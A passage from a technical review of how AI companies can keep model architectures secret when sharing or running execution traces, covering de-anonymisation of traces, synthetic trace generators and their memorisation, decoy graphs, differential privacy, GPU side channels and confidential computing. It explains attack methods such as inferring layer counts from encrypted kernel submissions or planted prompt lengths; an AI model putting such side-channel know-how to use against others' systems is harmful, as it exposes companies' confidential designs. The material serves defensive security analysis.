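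Heavy editing also made such data less useful. Reiss and colleagues point out that a sender can easily delete the dependencies between jobs by accident, and that researchers who don't know a job's purpose can't tell a general pattern from one specific to a single company. They also acknowledge that, with their method, "one cannot prove that everything has really been sanitized".

### How outsiders identified servers in anonymised traffic

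*Playing Devil's Advocate* (Coull, Wright and colleagues, 2007) tested these warnings on traffic records from three computer networks, after anonymising them with a leading method. The method gave each machine the same false address throughout, because researchers need to count each machine's traffic. The false addresses also still showed which machines were in the same part of the network.

Coull and colleagues profiled each of the busiest addresses by its usual connections, then compared the profiles with public information from search engines and the domain name system (DNS). They identified between 28% and 100% of the servers they targeted, depending on the network. They conclude that the leaks come from the same patterns that make the data useful, so stricter rules for individual fields would not fix them.

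The same approach should work on an execution trace with false operator names. If an operator called "op_17" appears once per layer in the forward pass and its inputs have the shapes of queries, keys and values, it is almost certainly attention. Coull and colleagues cite researchers who similarly identified network services from the size and timing of their messages, without the port numbers that normally identify them.

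An attacker can also plant a recognisable pattern in the data before it is recorded. *The role of network trace anonymization under attack* (2010) calls this the most powerful attack on anonymised traffic and reports that it was not difficult on a large network. Combining records, adding randomness and making fields less specific did little to stop it. An attacker might try something similar on an AI service by sending prompts of unusual lengths while the company records a trace. Anyone who recognised those lengths in the trace would know the number of tokens, which would help them work out the model's width from the message sizes. This would be harder on a busy service that processes many customers' prompts together, and it wouldn't work on a private training run.

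### Measuring what a hidden link reveals

A company that removes links from a trace needs to judge how easily a recipient could guess them. *Surrogate Parenthood* (Blaustein, Chapman and colleagues, 2011) proposes a measure of this called opacity, which ranges from 0 if the link is visible to 1 if an attacker has no way to infer it. It also proposes path utility, the average share of other nodes that each node remains connected to, with deleted nodes counting as zero.

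Their example is a graph of 11 nodes in which a sensitive node, f, lies between c and g. They compare four ways to protect it:

| Treatment of f | Path utility | Opacity of the link from f to g |
|---|---|---|
| Replace f with a vaguer node, keep its links | 0.38 | 0 |
| Delete f, link c directly to g | 0.27 | 1 |
| Replace f with a vaguer node, delete its links | 0.13 | 0.882 |
| Replace f with a vaguer node, delete its links, link c directly to g | 0.27 | 0.948 |

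The last option is better than the third on both measures. Deleting links leaves nodes that look suspiciously isolated, which the researchers assume an attacker is more likely to examine. A direct link from c to g makes the gap less obvious and keeps the path that users need. In tests on 50 artificial graphs of 200 nodes, adding such links always gave better results than deletion alone.

These scores would probably be too optimistic for a machine-learning trace, because Blaustein and colleagues exclude attackers who recognise familiar shapes in a graph, and someone who knows transformers would recognise them. A recipient who sees a skip connection in 31 layers will restore the one the sender removed from the 32nd. Cheney and Perera also criticise the method's informal definitions and lack of proofs.

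Their survey describes another measure, which counts the possible answers that fit the visible data. For a trace, these would be architectures. The operator counts from one pipeline stage of GPT-3 5B fit 16 combinations of layers and microbatches, but the number of messages left only one. The count is therefore meaningful only if it uses every remaining field. A high count can also be misleading. Cheney and Perera give the example of a greyscale image, where millions of alternatives could each differ from the original by a single pixel. Similarly, a thousand possible architectures that differ only in vocabulary size would hide very little.

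Dangwal, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Safer Program Behavior Sharing through Trace Wringing*, instead limit the number of bits shared about a trace, which caps how much can leak. They reduced records of memory accesses to between a few thousand and tens of thousands of bits while keeping them useful for testing caches. That limit rules out leaking a long list of customers' personal data, but Llama 3 8B's depth, width, feed-forward dimension, vocabulary size and two head counts take only 60 bits to write down. These would easily fit within a few thousand bits, so the limit could not by itself protect a standard architecture.

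### Agreements, public models and trade secrets

Because editing a trace is difficult and may not protect it, companies often control who sees the data. Reiss and colleagues mention that Reiss's university group received job records from large internet companies only after agreeing not to share them widely. Public collections can set conditions too. The Internet Traffic Archive makes users agree not to analyse the traffic in ways that get around its privacy protections. Such a promise is hard to enforce against anonymous downloaders, but a hardware maker that breaks a signed agreement risks losing its business relationship with the company that shared the trace.

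Other companies have stopped sharing traces altogether, according to Dangwal and colleagues. Some ask their engineers to write a simplified program that behaves like the real one, but these programs are tedious to write and predict performance poorly. Others only describe the workload in words.

The Chakra project has had automatic trace editing on its agenda for years but has not built it yet. Meta (2023) planned to build it into a model that generates traces, and Heo's 2024 slides list hiding sensitive details of customers' models as a requirement.

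When companies publish detailed traces, the model's design is often already public, as with the Chakra trace library. On 27 February 2025, two months after publishing the design of DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek (2025) released timelines of its training and inference systems, recorded with PyTorch's profiler. The company said it wanted to show how it overlaps communication with computation, so it mainly gave away engineering knowledge. In one of the inference timelines, DeepSeek spread the experts over 128 GPUs, each handling 128 requests with prompts of about 4,000 tokens.

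DeepSeek simulated perfectly balanced routing for these recordings, so every expert received the same amount of work. The recordings therefore don't show how DeepSeek's real traffic was distributed. A switch maker who relied on them could miss congestion caused by some experts receiving more traffic than others.

A company that wants legal protection for a secret design has to guard it. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive has similar requirements. Posting a full trace online would probably end the protection for any part of the architecture that a reader could easily work out from it. Sending an edited trace to one vendor under a confidentiality agreement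 would be much easier to defend as reasonable.

Both laws generally allow people to reverse-engineer a product they obtained lawfully, so an agreement that only forbids passing on the file might leave the vendor free to work out the architecture and use it. The agreement should also prohibit attempts to reconstruct the model and limit how the vendor may use anything it learns.

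## Do synthetic traces and decoys hide the original?

A company that doesn't want to edit a real trace could share an artificial one. A program can learn from many recorded traces and generate new ones, or write a trace from a description of a model that never ran. A company can also send the real graph hidden among fakes. The main decoy system's developers tested it against an attacker, but those who built the learned generators assumed that their output was safe to share.

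### Learning from real traces

The generator that Sridharan and colleagues described in 2023 covers only communication. It first combines the traces of all the GPUs in a job into one "master trace" to keep them consistent, because a replay can fail if one GPU starts an all-reduce that the others in its group never join. This step loses no information, so it protects nothing by itself. A chain of smaller generators then produces a new master trace, choosing the number of GPUs, the length of the sequence, the kinds of collective and the message sizes in roughly the proportions found in production.

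The message sizes come from a Gaussian mixture, which describes data as a blend of bell curves:

p(x) = w₁N(x; μ₁, σ₁²) + w₂N(x; μ₂, σ₂²) + …

Each curve N has a centre μ, a spread σ and a weight w, which is the share of messages it accounts for. The generator picks a curve according to the weights and draws a random size from it. Sridharan and colleagues write that the generated sizes matched the real ones "relatively well", but they give no error figure. They also write that the synthetic traces replayed correctly on their training cluster.

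They also argue that the randomness naturally obscures the production data, but averaging many random draws can still reveal the centre of a curve. Suppose a company trained the generator mostly on one model whose messages always contain 8,388,608 numbers, like the reduce-scatters in GPT-3 5B. If the fitted curve had a spread of 1%, the average of 10,000 synthetic messages would typically be within about 839 of the true size. If the model was trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, dividing the average by 2,048 would give a width of 4,096, plus or minus 0.4. A generator trained on many different models would hide each one better, because the recipient couldn't easily tell which curves belonged to which model.

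*LayerDAG* (Li, Shitole and colleagues, 2024) generates the dependency graph itself. It sorts a graph's operations into levels. The first level contains the operations that depend on nothing, and every other operation goes one level below the deepest operation it depends on. To create a new graph, it works down one level at a time, predicting how many operations the next level has, choosing their types, and linking them to earlier operations. It stops when it predicts an empty level.

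The program chooses types and links by diffusion, a technique common in image generators. During training, the program randomly corrupts real graphs, and a neural network learns to restore them. During generation, it starts from random choices and improves them over several rounds, which lets it adjust the choices within a level to fit one another. This helps it follow rules such as giving a matrix multiplication exactly two inputs.

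To test the results, Li and colleagues trained one model on real graphs and another on synthetic graphs to predict how a graph would perform on hardware. They then evaluated both models on real graphs. The last three columns show the correlation between predicted and measured performance, where 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Graphs | Operations in largest graph | Trained on real graphs | Trained on LayerDAG's graphs | Trained on best rival's graphs |
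|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning programs on Google's TPU chips | 6,301 | 394 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| C programs on reconfigurable chips | 2,062 | 356 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Neural networks on phone processors | 2,000 | 339 | 0.996 | 0.990 | 0.980 |

LayerDAG did best on all three, but correlation overstates the quality of the synthetic graphs. For the phone networks, the average prediction error tripled, from 0.3 to 0.9, so the synthetic graphs preserved the networks' ranking much better than their running times.

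None of the datasets contains Chakra traces, which are far larger. In one run of GPT-3 175B, each GPU performed over 187,000 operations, about 475 times as many as LayerDAG's largest graph contains. LayerDAG also handles only categorical attributes, such as operator types, though Li and colleagues say they could extend it to continuous values.

The generator did much worse on workloads unlike its training data. When the researchers left the slowest fifth of the TPU graphs out of training and then asked for new graphs with those running times, the correlation was 0.22, compared with 0.81 for real graphs. This is a serious weakness for a hardware maker that wants to prepare for larger models.

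Li and colleagues say that synthetic graphs could let companies share data without compromising intellectual property, but they report no test of this. A generator that merely copied its training graphs would score as well as the real data on their measure of quality.

Similarly, *TraceSynth* (2026) claims that synthetic traces of operating-system events preserve a workload's statistics without exposing customers' identifiers. It cites accuracy above 96% as evidence that the traces are plausible. High accuracy shows that the traces are realistic, but it doesn't show that they are private.

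### Generators that remember their training data

Diffusion models for images often replicate their training data, according to *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025). In *Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that diffusion models for graphs can also replicate theirs. Their attacker sees only the generated graphs, as the recipient of synthetic traces would. The attacker pairs each generated graph with the one most similar to it and keeps the links they share, because recurring links probably come from a training graph.

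The researchers tried this on three kinds of diffusion model and six datasets, and at best recovered 36% of the training graphs exactly. Another of their attacks guesses whether a particular graph was in the training set. Given one graph from the training set and one from outside it, this attack would at its best rank them correctly 99.9% of the time. This fell to 89.5% when the attacker had practised on a different dataset.

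Nobody appears to have tried these attacks on LayerDAG or on execution traces. Traces might be more vulnerable than most graphs, because a company that records the same model every day would train the generator on many near-copies of one graph.

Wang and colleagues suggest protecting the training graphs or the generated ones by adding and removing a few unimportant links. This does little harm in a social network, but in an execution trace one false link can give an operator an input it cannot accept, or create a loop.

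The usual checks for copying can also miss memorisation. Jamadandi and Keriven (2026), in *Your Discrete Graph Diffusion Model is Secretly Memorizing*, trained models on a single artificial graph. The graphs these models generated got no closer to the original as training continued, by two standard measures of similarity. But when the researchers deleted 60% of the links in a 256-node training graph, the model restored 96.9% of them. A reference model based only on the statistical rule behind the graph restored 7.7%.

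Stopping training earlier would not have helped, because every saved version that produced graphs with the right structure had already begun to memorise the original.

Training on a single graph is an extreme case, and this test requires both the generator and a damaged copy of the graph. Someone who receives only synthetic traces has neither. But if a company shared its generator and separately sent a trace with some links removed, the recipient might be able to restore them.

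A generator can also reveal a secret without memorising any particular graph. Wang and colleagues estimated the average number of links per node in one training set to within 0.005 by measuring the generated graphs. A good generator is supposed to preserve such averages. If all of a company's models are 8,192 wide, a generator that accurately reproduces their message sizes will reveal that width.

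### Writing a trace from a description

A trace generator that uses no real traces cannot memorise one. STAGE, from Man and colleagues, needs only a description of the model and of how to divide it among GPUs. It assembles the model from standard blocks, then derives what each GPU does and which messages the GPUs exchange.

A feed-forward block of width H can have two matrices, H × 4H and 4H × H. With eight-way tensor parallelism, each GPU holds an eighth of each matrix. If H is 4,096, the two pieces are 4,096 × 2,048 and 2,048 × 4,096. Each GPU's second multiplication gives only part of a sum, but the next step requires the total. STAGE detects this mismatch and inserts an all-reduce.

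The method is accurate as well as fast. Simulated total running times differed from real ones by 3.53% on average. Predicted peak memory was about 97% of the measured figure, excluding the memory that the software takes up at startup.

Man and colleagues checked STAGE against real systems with up to 128 GPUs, but it can describe far larger ones. It generated the workload of a 540-billion-parameter model on about 32,000 GPUs in 28 minutes, and can generate one for 128,000 GPUs within hours. The researchers knew of no publicly accessible system with 128,000 GPUs, so they could not compare that workload with a recording.

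How much a STAGE trace reveals depends on which model is described. A hardware maker that describes a public model learns nothing about anyone's secret design. If a company described its own secret model, the trace would contain the model's real dimensions and connections, much like a recorded trace, but would leave out file names, leftover code and measured times.

For a new kind of layer, a STAGE trace could even reveal more than a recording. A recording might show the layer as a single custom operator, but STAGE needs a description of the operations inside it. The paper's example is a state-space layer, an alternative to attention, which takes eight lines to describe. Each line gives an operation and the shape of its result.

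The company might also add real data to make the trace more accurate. By default, STAGE gives each expert in a mixture-of-experts model an equal chance of receiving a token. Replacing these equal probabilities with measured ones would reveal how the company's model routes tokens.

STAGE is more useful for writing a deliberately false description. If the company changes the width once, STAGE updates every shape, message size and operation count to match, which is very hard to do by hand in a recorded trace. The company could send the real description along with several false ones, without saying which is real, so that the hardware maker doesn't tune its product only for the wrong model.

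### Hiding the real graph among decoys

In *PROTEUS* (2024), Gao, Haghifam and colleagues use decoys to hide a model from an outside company hired to make it run faster. Their system cuts the model's graph into pieces of similar size and generates decoys for each piece. A neural network generates realistic patterns of links, and the system selects those that resemble the real piece. Another program fills them with operators, making sure that each operator has the right inputs and that the sequence looks plausible.

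The outside company optimises all the pieces without knowing which are real. The owner then throws away the decoys and joins the real pieces back together.

If a model is cut into n pieces and each piece is given k decoys, an attacker has k + 1 choices for each piece and (k + 1)ⁿ possible models. Gao and colleagues cut the language model BERT into 16 pieces and added 20 decoys for each, which gives 21¹⁶, or about 1.4 × 10²¹, combinations.

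This protection makes the models somewhat slower, because the outside company can't merge operators that are in different pieces. With the optimiser ONNX Runtime, the models took 8% longer to run on average than when optimised whole, and 12% longer at worst. With Hidet, another optimiser, the average slowdown was about 2%. Gao and colleagues recommend pieces of 8 to 16 operators, which keep the average slowdown below 10%.

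Decoys also add work. According to the appendix to *PROTEUS*, optimising a model took 6 seconds on average with Hidet, and adding 50 decoys per piece would increase that to about 5 minutes. That is acceptable for an automatic tool but probably not for an engineer working by hand.

### How well the decoys worked

The number of combinations is a good measure of protection only if an attacker can't tell real pieces from decoys. Gao and colleagues tested this by training a classifier on other models' pieces and decoys. They assumed that the attacker knew how strict to make the classifier so that it would discard as many decoys as possible without discarding a real piece. If the classifier recognises a share s of the decoys, the number of remaining combinations is about:

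[1 + (1 − s) × k]ⁿ

For BERT, it recognised 91% of the decoys. That left an average of 1 + 0.09 × 20 = 2.8 candidates per piece instead of 21, so the 16 pieces had only about 14 million (2.8¹⁶) possible combinations. The table compares Proteus with a simpler method that uses the same kind of link patterns but fills them with random operators.

| Model | Pieces | All combinations | Left with random operators | Left with Proteus |
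|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (images) | 10 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 1 | 6.1 × 10¹⁰ |
| Inception (images) | 19 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 7,690 | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| BERT (language) | 16 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 3 | 1.4 × 10⁷ |
| XLM (language) | 25 | 1.1 × 10³³ | 1 | 3.0 × 10¹¹ |

Proteus's decoys were usually much harder to recognise than the random ones. The paper's summary says Proteus hides a model among up to 10³² possibilities, but at most 1.2 × 10²³ remained in its main test.

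The decoys worked least well for language models, the models hardware makers most want to know about. The classifier recognised 86% to 91% of the decoys for the three language models, compared with 12% to 45% for the six image models. A computer checking 1,000 combinations a second would get through all 14 million for BERT in under four hours, although the attacker would need some way to recognise the right one.

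People found the decoys much harder to spot. Thirteen machine-learning researchers from the authors' institution looked at 20 graphs, half of them real, and got 52% right, about the same as guessing. This is weak evidence of how well the decoys would fool an attacker with a classifier.

The classifier judged each piece separately, but an attacker could also compare the pieces. Transformer layers repeat, so fragments of the same layer should appear among the candidates for many pieces, while the decoys need not repeat in the same way. Neighbouring pieces also have to fit together. If these clues identified 12 of BERT's 16 pieces, only about 61 combinations would remain for the other four.

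An attacker may not need the whole model. If the company's secret is one new block that fits inside a single piece, the attacker has to pick it out of 21 candidates, or about three after using the classifier. The total number of combinations greatly overstates the protection for such a secret.

A better attack can weaken an existing defence. NeurObfuscator, which predates Proteus, altered a network's operations to mislead anyone reconstructing its layers from side channels. *NeuroUnlock* (2022) trained a model on pairs of original and disguised networks to reverse the changes, and reduced the error in the recovered layers by 52% on average. The paper then proposed a more random disguise that resisted this attack better. Proteus's results likewise apply only to the attacks that Gao and colleagues tried.

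Decoys would also suit hardware makers less well than companies that optimise models. An optimisation company can process each piece separately, and the model's owner can throw away the results for the decoys. But a chip designer needs to know how the whole model behaves, including which communication overlaps with which computation. If 20 of every 21 pieces are fake, the designer might tune the chip mostly for workloads that don't exist.

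### What a formal guarantee would promise

A formal guarantee covers every possible attack under its assumptions, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. The best-known is differential privacy, which limits how much one record can affect what a program releases. Suppose two datasets, D and D′, are identical except for one record. For every set of possible outputs S, the program must satisfy:

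P(output in S, given D) ≤ e^ε × P(output in S, given D′)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, adding or removing a record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.11, so the recipient can learn very little about whether the record was included.

How well differential privacy protects execution traces depends on what counts as a record. If each trace is a record and a company trains the generator on 1,000 traces of one model, differential privacy protects each trace but not what the traces have in common, such as the model's width. With an ε of 0.1 per trace, the guarantee for all 1,000 together has an ε of 1,000 × 0.1 = 100, which is useless because e¹⁰⁰ is about 10⁴³.

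Treating all the traces of one model as a single record would protect its architecture. But the generator would then need traces of many models to learn anything useful, and few companies have enough. Companies could pool their traces, but the synthetic traces would then show what their models have in common. A vendor that wanted to tune its hardware for one company's unusual design would learn almost nothing about that design.

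Gao and colleagues point out that adding noise directly to a single architecture would stop the model from working correctly. A trace used only for simulation doesn't have to compute correct answers, but its shapes and links still have to fit together.

In *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) address secrets that a whole dataset reveals, such as an average. They measure the risk as an attacker's highest possible probability of guessing the secret to within a chosen margin. They prove limits on how low this risk can be for a given amount of distortion, and propose rounding-based methods that come close to those limits in some cases.

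Suppose a switch maker knows only that a model's average message is between 100 and 200 megabytes, with every size equally likely. The company divides this range into two bins of 50 megabytes and shifts all the message sizes so that their average falls in the middle of the correct bin. If a guess within 5 megabytes counts as a success, the switch maker's best guess succeeds 10 ÷ 50 = 20% of the time. But the shifted average could be off by as much as 25 megabytes, which may be too much for a test of network congestion.

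The guarantee covers only the secret the company chose. In this example, the number of collectives could still reveal how many layers the model has. The 20% is also too low if the switch maker knows that widths are usually multiples of 128, because some message sizes are then much more likely than others.

Researchers have used differential privacy for related data. *NetDPSyn* (2024) applies it to synthetic records of network traffic, and *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) is a general guide to making synthetic data with it. Nobody appears to have published a generator of machine-learning execution traces with a differential privacy guarantee.

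## How can others be kept from recording a trace themselves?

A company that shares no traces may still run its model on machines that other people own or use. Another customer on the same server can measure delays or power use. The cloud host can observe much more because it controls the machine. An employee who can change the model's code can switch on the profiler and record a full execution trace. Most defences hinder only some of these observers.

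| Defence | Whom it hinders | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reserving GPU performance counters for administrators | Other customers | Developers need permission to profile their own work |
| Hiding power and temperature readings | Other customers | Customers can't monitor their GPU as closely |
| Dividing a GPU into partitions | Other customers, in part | One customer's idle capacity can't help another |
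| Encrypting memory and disabling tracing (confidential computing) | The cloud host and other customers | Roughly 1% to 40% of speed, and the use of the profiler |
| Adding operators as a disguise | Anyone who infers the architecture from measurements | Extra computation |
| Scattering the weights in GPU memory | Anyone who copies raw memory | Slower loading |
| Treating profiler files like source code | Insiders, and outsiders who find stray files | Engineers' time |

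### Counters and sensors

A GPU's performance counters are running totals of its activity. In 2018, researchers showed that ordinary users could use them to spy on other programs. The US government's entry for the flaw, NIST's *CVE-2018-6260*, says the counters may expose data from other applications to anyone with local access to the machine.

NVIDIA responded by reserving the counters for administrators. According to NVIDIA's *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*, the restriction began with driver versions 418.43 on Linux and 419.17 on Windows. From version R610, an administrator can also grant access to particular users or groups. But an older setting still gives everyone on the machine access to the counters and overrides these permissions, so a cloud customer can't assume the restriction is in force.

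The restriction keeps ordinary users from reading the counters that Leaky DNN used to infer layers on a shared GPU. It doesn't stop the cloud host, who is an administrator. It also doesn't stop an insider who can edit the training program, because PyTorch's trace observer records operators on the CPU without GPU counters.

Ordinary users could still read power and temperature, and Chaudhuri and colleagues used those readings to identify models. When they reported this, NVIDIA replied that operators should disable such telemetry in security-sensitive uses, such as partitioned GPUs and confidential computing, which leaves the decision to the operator.

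Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest showing customers only utilisation and memory use, with a warning if the GPU gets too hot, but they did not test this. Memory use was one of the readings that helped the MIT classifiers recognise neural networks, so the remaining figures might still give a model away. The host could also still see the readings hidden from customers, or could attach a probe to the power supply instead.

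### What crosses a partition

Multi-Instance GPU would stop Kim and colleagues' waiting-time attack because each partition has its own processing units and memory, but the partitions still share some parts of the system.

On the GH200, Nazaraliyev and colleagues traced the leak to two of these parts: a pool of hardware counters that track which pages of CPU memory the GPU uses most, and the driver that moves those pages to the GPU. Work in one partition could use up the pool or delay the driver for another. Besides identifying language models, the researchers used the delays to estimate how many tokens a small model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens.

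Nazaraliyev and colleagues propose giving each GPU partition its own counters and separating the driver's work for each one. The counters would need a hardware change. NVIDIA's virtual-GPU software separates the drivers, but it doesn't yet support the GH200's Arm processor. They also warn that the delays might move to the program that manages the virtual GPUs.

Giving each customer a whole GPU may not stop one from spying on another. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) spied on one GPU from another in the same server, with no special permissions and with the counters closed. Both GPUs used the same memory controller, the circuit that handles access to the CPU's main memory. When one GPU wrote to many different memory pages, the other GPU's reads took longer.

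The researchers used the length of these slowdowns to estimate how long a language model's answers were, with a correlation of 0.99. They could also often tell whether the model had refused a request, because some models' refusals are shorter than their answers. They did not try to recover the model's architecture. The attack failed on about a third of newly started victim programs and on a production serving system whose memory traffic came in short bursts.

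Placing the two customers on separate memory controllers almost removed the signal. A neighbour on the same controller lengthened each read by hundreds of nanoseconds, while one on a different controller added less than a nanosecond. Separating customers this way leaves the cloud host fewer places to put each one. A company could avoid neighbours by renting the whole server, but it would pay for any GPUs it didn't use, and the host could still record a trace.

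The links between GPUs can leak too. *NVBleed* (2025) describes attacks on NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. For large models, NVLink often carries the collectives, and their number can reveal a model's depth. Nazaraliyev and colleagues point out that measuring contention on NVLink requires saturating it, which gets harder as the links get faster.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing aims to keep out even the owner of the machine. The processor encrypts a program's memory with keys that the host's operating system never has. The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running, so a model's owner can check the software before sending it the model. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the protected environment also disables traces, counters and breakpoints.

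Asad and Grunseid (2026) found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that, with confidential computing on, NVIDIA's profiler still ran on a B200 but its kernel tracing was automatically disabled. A debug mode restores the timing of individual kernel submissions, so a company has to make sure that nobody can turn it on. The company's own engineers also lose kernel tracing. They would probably tune the model on an unprotected machine, and the traces they recorded there would need protection too.

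In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the weights and architecture arrive encrypted, but the program that loads them does not. Others could reverse-engineer any secrets inside that program, so it must work with any architecture. If a company wrote its new kind of layer directly into the program, it would reveal that layer.

Attestation can also hinder an insider. If the insider alters the program to record a trace, the attestation changes, and the server that holds the decryption keys can withhold them. However, an insider who can edit that server's rules could allow the altered program.

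Estimates of how much confidential computing slows inference vary widely. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models, but they divided by the slower speed. Relative to normal speed, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%.

| Workload | Hardware | Loss of speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
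| Text generation, well-tuned software | B200 | 1–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Text generation, standard software | B200 | 30–40% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training | Eight B200s | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Text generation, Mistral-7B | One H100 | 15.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| Text generation, Qwen3-30B-A3B | One H100 | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which probably benefits from a low figure, but they explain how to reach it. Confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds each time the CPU submits a kernel to the GPU. In a test with 181 submissions per step of text generation, each step took 2.4 times as long. When a CUDA graph combined the submissions into one, the step took only 4% longer. The slowdown in training came entirely from encrypting the traffic between GPUs, so this kind of tuning would not remove it.

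### What timing and traffic still show

Encryption hides a message's contents but not when it is sent or, usually, its length. The 181 submissions in that test came from five matrix multiplications in each of 36 layers, plus one for the output layer. Anyone who knew this pattern and could count the encrypted submissions could subtract one and divide by five to get the number of layers. Asad and Grunseid did not test whether a cloud host could do this. A CUDA graph would reduce the submissions to one, so the change that restores the speed would also hide the number of layers from anyone counting submissions.

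Attacks on protected CPUs give reason for caution. Park and colleagues reconstructed architectures inside Intel's SGX enclaves from timing alone, and they note that researchers have applied the underlying technique to other protected environments. They also describe HyperTheft, an attack on AMD's protected environment. AMD's deterministic encryption always produced the same encrypted text for the same data at the same address, so an observer could see when values repeated. HyperTheft used this to help train a copy of the model.

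None of these studies tested an attack on a GPU in confidential mode, so they don't show how well that mode would hide an architecture from a host that measures timing. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) lists side-channel leakage from language models among the open problems of confidential computing. Cryptographic methods that need no trusted hardware are not yet practical for large models because, according to the paper, they add 100- to 10,000-fold overhead.

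NVIDIA's confidential mode protects the connections between GPUs joined by NVLink, but not the ordinary network between racks. A company that trains a model across many racks would have to encrypt that traffic itself. Even then, the host could see the size and timing of the messages.

### Disguising the model while it runs

A company can also let others measure the run but make the measurements misleading. NeurObfuscator did this, but NeuroUnlock later reversed much of the obfuscation.

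Adding dummy layers would be a simple way to disguise a transformer's depth. Because of Llama's skip connections, a layer whose two output matrices contain only zeros passes its input on unchanged. Eight such layers would make Llama 3 8B look 40 layers deep to someone counting kernels, but they would also add about 23% to the matrix arithmetic for each token, which is a lot of extra computation to hide one number. The disguise would not fool anyone who could read the weights and see the zeros.

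Chaudhuri and colleagues propose keeping several smaller or simplified versions of a model and picking one at random for each run. They did not test this either. The versions would need different tensor shapes, because setting weights to zero did not stop InferNet from recognising a model. An observer with enough measurements might still learn to recognise every version. The company would also have to produce and store several models, some of them probably worse than the original.

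*Phantom* (Bai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2025) adds layers to a model to make a stolen copy useless. It combines a GPU with an SGX enclave, and without authorisation the model's accuracy falls to 10% on a test with ten kinds of image and 1% on a test with a hundred, about the same as guessing. This protects the model's abilities more than its design, since a thief could still learn a good deal about the architecture from a model that gives wrong answers. Bai and colleagues report 35% less delay than a recent rival defence, but that doesn't show how much slower Phantom is than an unprotected model.

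### Scattering the weights

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) protects the weights from someone who copies raw GPU memory or taps the connection between the CPU and the GPU. Software for running language models usually puts each weight matrix in one continuous stretch of memory, which makes the matrices easy to find in a copy. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters their contents across memory in two-megabyte pages. It also fills the connection with dummy traffic, which increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

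Without CloakLM, the researchers reconstructed up to 11 gigabytes of weights from copied memory in about eight hours. With it, they could not reconstruct even a 64-megabyte model in that time. Their attack rearranged pages of memory until the model gave a known correct answer. A 64-megabyte model fills 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders. A cleverer attacker might not have to try them all, for example if the values in a page showed which matrix it came from.

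CloakLM did not measurably slow text generation as long as it rarely reshuffled the pages. Loading took about 9 seconds longer for a model with 8 billion parameters and 36 seconds longer for one with 30 billion.

CloakLM is not designed to hide the architecture. The attacker in the memory test already knew it, so a leaked execution trace would have revealed little new. Jain and colleagues also exclude timing and power attacks, and any attacker who controls the operating system and could look up where the pages went. They only simulated tapping the connection, using a small classifier, so that test is weaker evidence than the memory test.

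CloakLM may be useful even alongside confidential computing. Jain and colleagues say that confidential mode controls access to GPU memory but doesn't encrypt its contents, so a physical probe could still read the weights. Asad and Grunseid say the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but their detailed list of what the hardware encrypts includes only the connections to and between GPUs, which suggests that Jain and colleagues are right.

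### Profiler files

An engineer who profiles a slow training job creates a file that may describe most of the model's architecture. If the engineer leaves it in a log folder, attaches it to a bug report or copies it to shared storage, people without access to the model's code may be able to open the trace. The hardware defences above would not help, because the model's owner made the recording.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that a model's owner must be able to ensure that nobody logs or copies the architecture outside the protected environment. Profiler files and the folder of generated kernel code that PyTorch may save beside them therefore need the same access rules as source code. A company that records traces automatically, as Meta did every day in 2023, should also delete old ones on a schedule, because a trace of an old model may still describe much of its successor.

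Bug reports need particular care because they are meant to give outsiders enough detail to reproduce a problem. If one kernel is slow, a replay file for that single operator is often all they need. A full profile sent to a hardware maker's support team needs the same precautions as any other shared trace.
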